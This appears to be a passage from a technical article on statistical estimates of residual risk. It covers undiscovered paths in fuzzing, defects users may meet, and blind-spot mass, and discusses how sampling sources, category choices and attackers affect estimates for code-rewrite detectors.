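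Böhme tested these estimates on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. They worked well for some, such as the network analyzer Wireshark. After six hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and it found only 29 more over the next 94 hours. For the XML library libxml2, the estimates were too low. After 48 hours, they implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but the fuzzer had found over 10,800 after 800 hours and was probably still missing some.

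One fuzzing run on libjpeg-turbo seemed to level off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after some 65 hours. The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them, so a single lucky input can lead it to a whole new region of the program. The chance of finding a given error therefore rises during the test, and the inputs no longer come from a fixed source. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias and develop new estimators to deal with it.

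### Defects that users will meet

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same ratio to reports from people trying out a program before release. The ratio then estimates the chance that the next user will meet a defect that nobody has reported. A fuzzer's estimate, by contrast, concerns random inputs, which may look nothing like ordinary use.

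They describe the ratio as a conservative upper bound. They suppose that some reports come from an unlimited group of rare defects, each of which appears at most once. The observed data are most likely if every defect with a single report belongs to this group, and the estimated probability that a report comes from the group is then $f_1/n$. Some of the defects with a single report are common ones that happened to appear once, so the estimate is too high on average.

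The margin of safety is very small, though. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%. This gap is the difference between 24 draws and 25 in the identity above. In general, the average excess is at most $1/n$, or 0.2 percentage points for a sample of 500. Individual estimates vary much more than that, and only 53% in the simulation were at or above the true value. An evaluator who needs an upper bound should add a margin for sampling error.

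The method also needs a record of every encounter. If a bug tracker has one entry per defect, every defect appears once, so the estimate is 100% however thorough the testing was. The same would happen if an evaluator treated a catalogue of 51 operators as a sample of 51 rewrites. It would also happen with the transformations that Hooda and colleagues obtained by asking a language model each time for one it had not already proposed. Those lists are useful for testing, but the method can't use them to estimate how much is missing.

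### Kinds with too few examples

Seeing one example of a kind reveals little about how a classifier handles the rest. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore measure how much of a distribution belongs to states that have appeared fewer than $\tau$ times:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[N_n(x) < \tau],$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of state $x$ and $N_n(x)$ is how often it appeared in $n$ draws. With $\tau = 1$, this is the share of states that have never appeared.

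The shuffling argument also applies to this case. If the last rewrite is of a kind that appears five times in the sample, four rewrites of the same kind came before it. The share of rewrites whose kind appears at most five times therefore estimates the chance that the next rewrite will be of a kind with fewer than five earlier examples. In the invented sample, that share is 94/500, or about 19%, compared with 4% for new kinds.

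Pal and colleagues applied the idea to wrist-worn motion sensors that recognize what a person is doing and to 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. In both cases, about 95% of the distribution was in states with fewer than five examples. They used observed frequencies as the probabilities, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so their figures are probably a little too low.

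They also split a model's accuracy into the parts contributed by well-supported states and by all other states. Suppose 96% of rewrites are of kinds the evaluator has seen, and a detector is right on 90% of those. The seen kinds contribute 0.96 × 90%, or 86.4 percentage points, and the unseen 4% contribute between 0 and 4 points. Average accuracy on this source is then between 86.4% and 90.4%, if the 96% and 90% figures are correct.

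### How the source and the kinds affect the answer

The estimate depends on how the evaluator divides rewrites into kinds. If "any edit" is a single kind, the estimate for unseen kinds is zero as soon as the sample contains two edits. If every distinct edit is its own kind, nearly all of them appear only once and the estimate is close to 100%. Pal and colleagues showed this with 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors. Sorting them by activity gave 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of poorly supported states rose each time, though the recordings were the same.

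A useful division would group rewrites that affect the classifier in similar ways, but the evaluator can't know in advance which ones do. The loop conversions that Xu and colleagues compared often caused different mistakes, so even "convert a loop" can be too broad a group. The evaluator should fix the division before counting, because merging a few rare kinds afterwards can easily lower the estimate.

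When one sampled item contains several kinds, as a code change often does, $f_1/n$ instead estimates the average number of new kinds per item. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains, for code coverage, that this average is an upper bound on the probability that the next item contains anything new. If one change in a hundred introduced five new kinds and the rest introduced none, the average would be 0.05 new kinds per change, but the probability of a change containing anything new would be only 0.01.

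The source of the sample matters at least as much. Changes to open-source C projects show which edits those programmers make, and the mix may be different in a company's private code or in code that a language model wrote. An evaluator could sample each source separately, but an estimate from one does not apply to the others.

An attacker does not draw from any of these sources. Böhme acknowledges that anyone can write a small program with a branch that random testing will almost never reach, but says that typical programs don't look like that. This is a reasonable answer for software written in good faith, but an attacker can choose the rare case. If only 4% of programmers' edits are of kinds that the evaluator has never seen, an attacker who knows one of those kinds can still use it every time.
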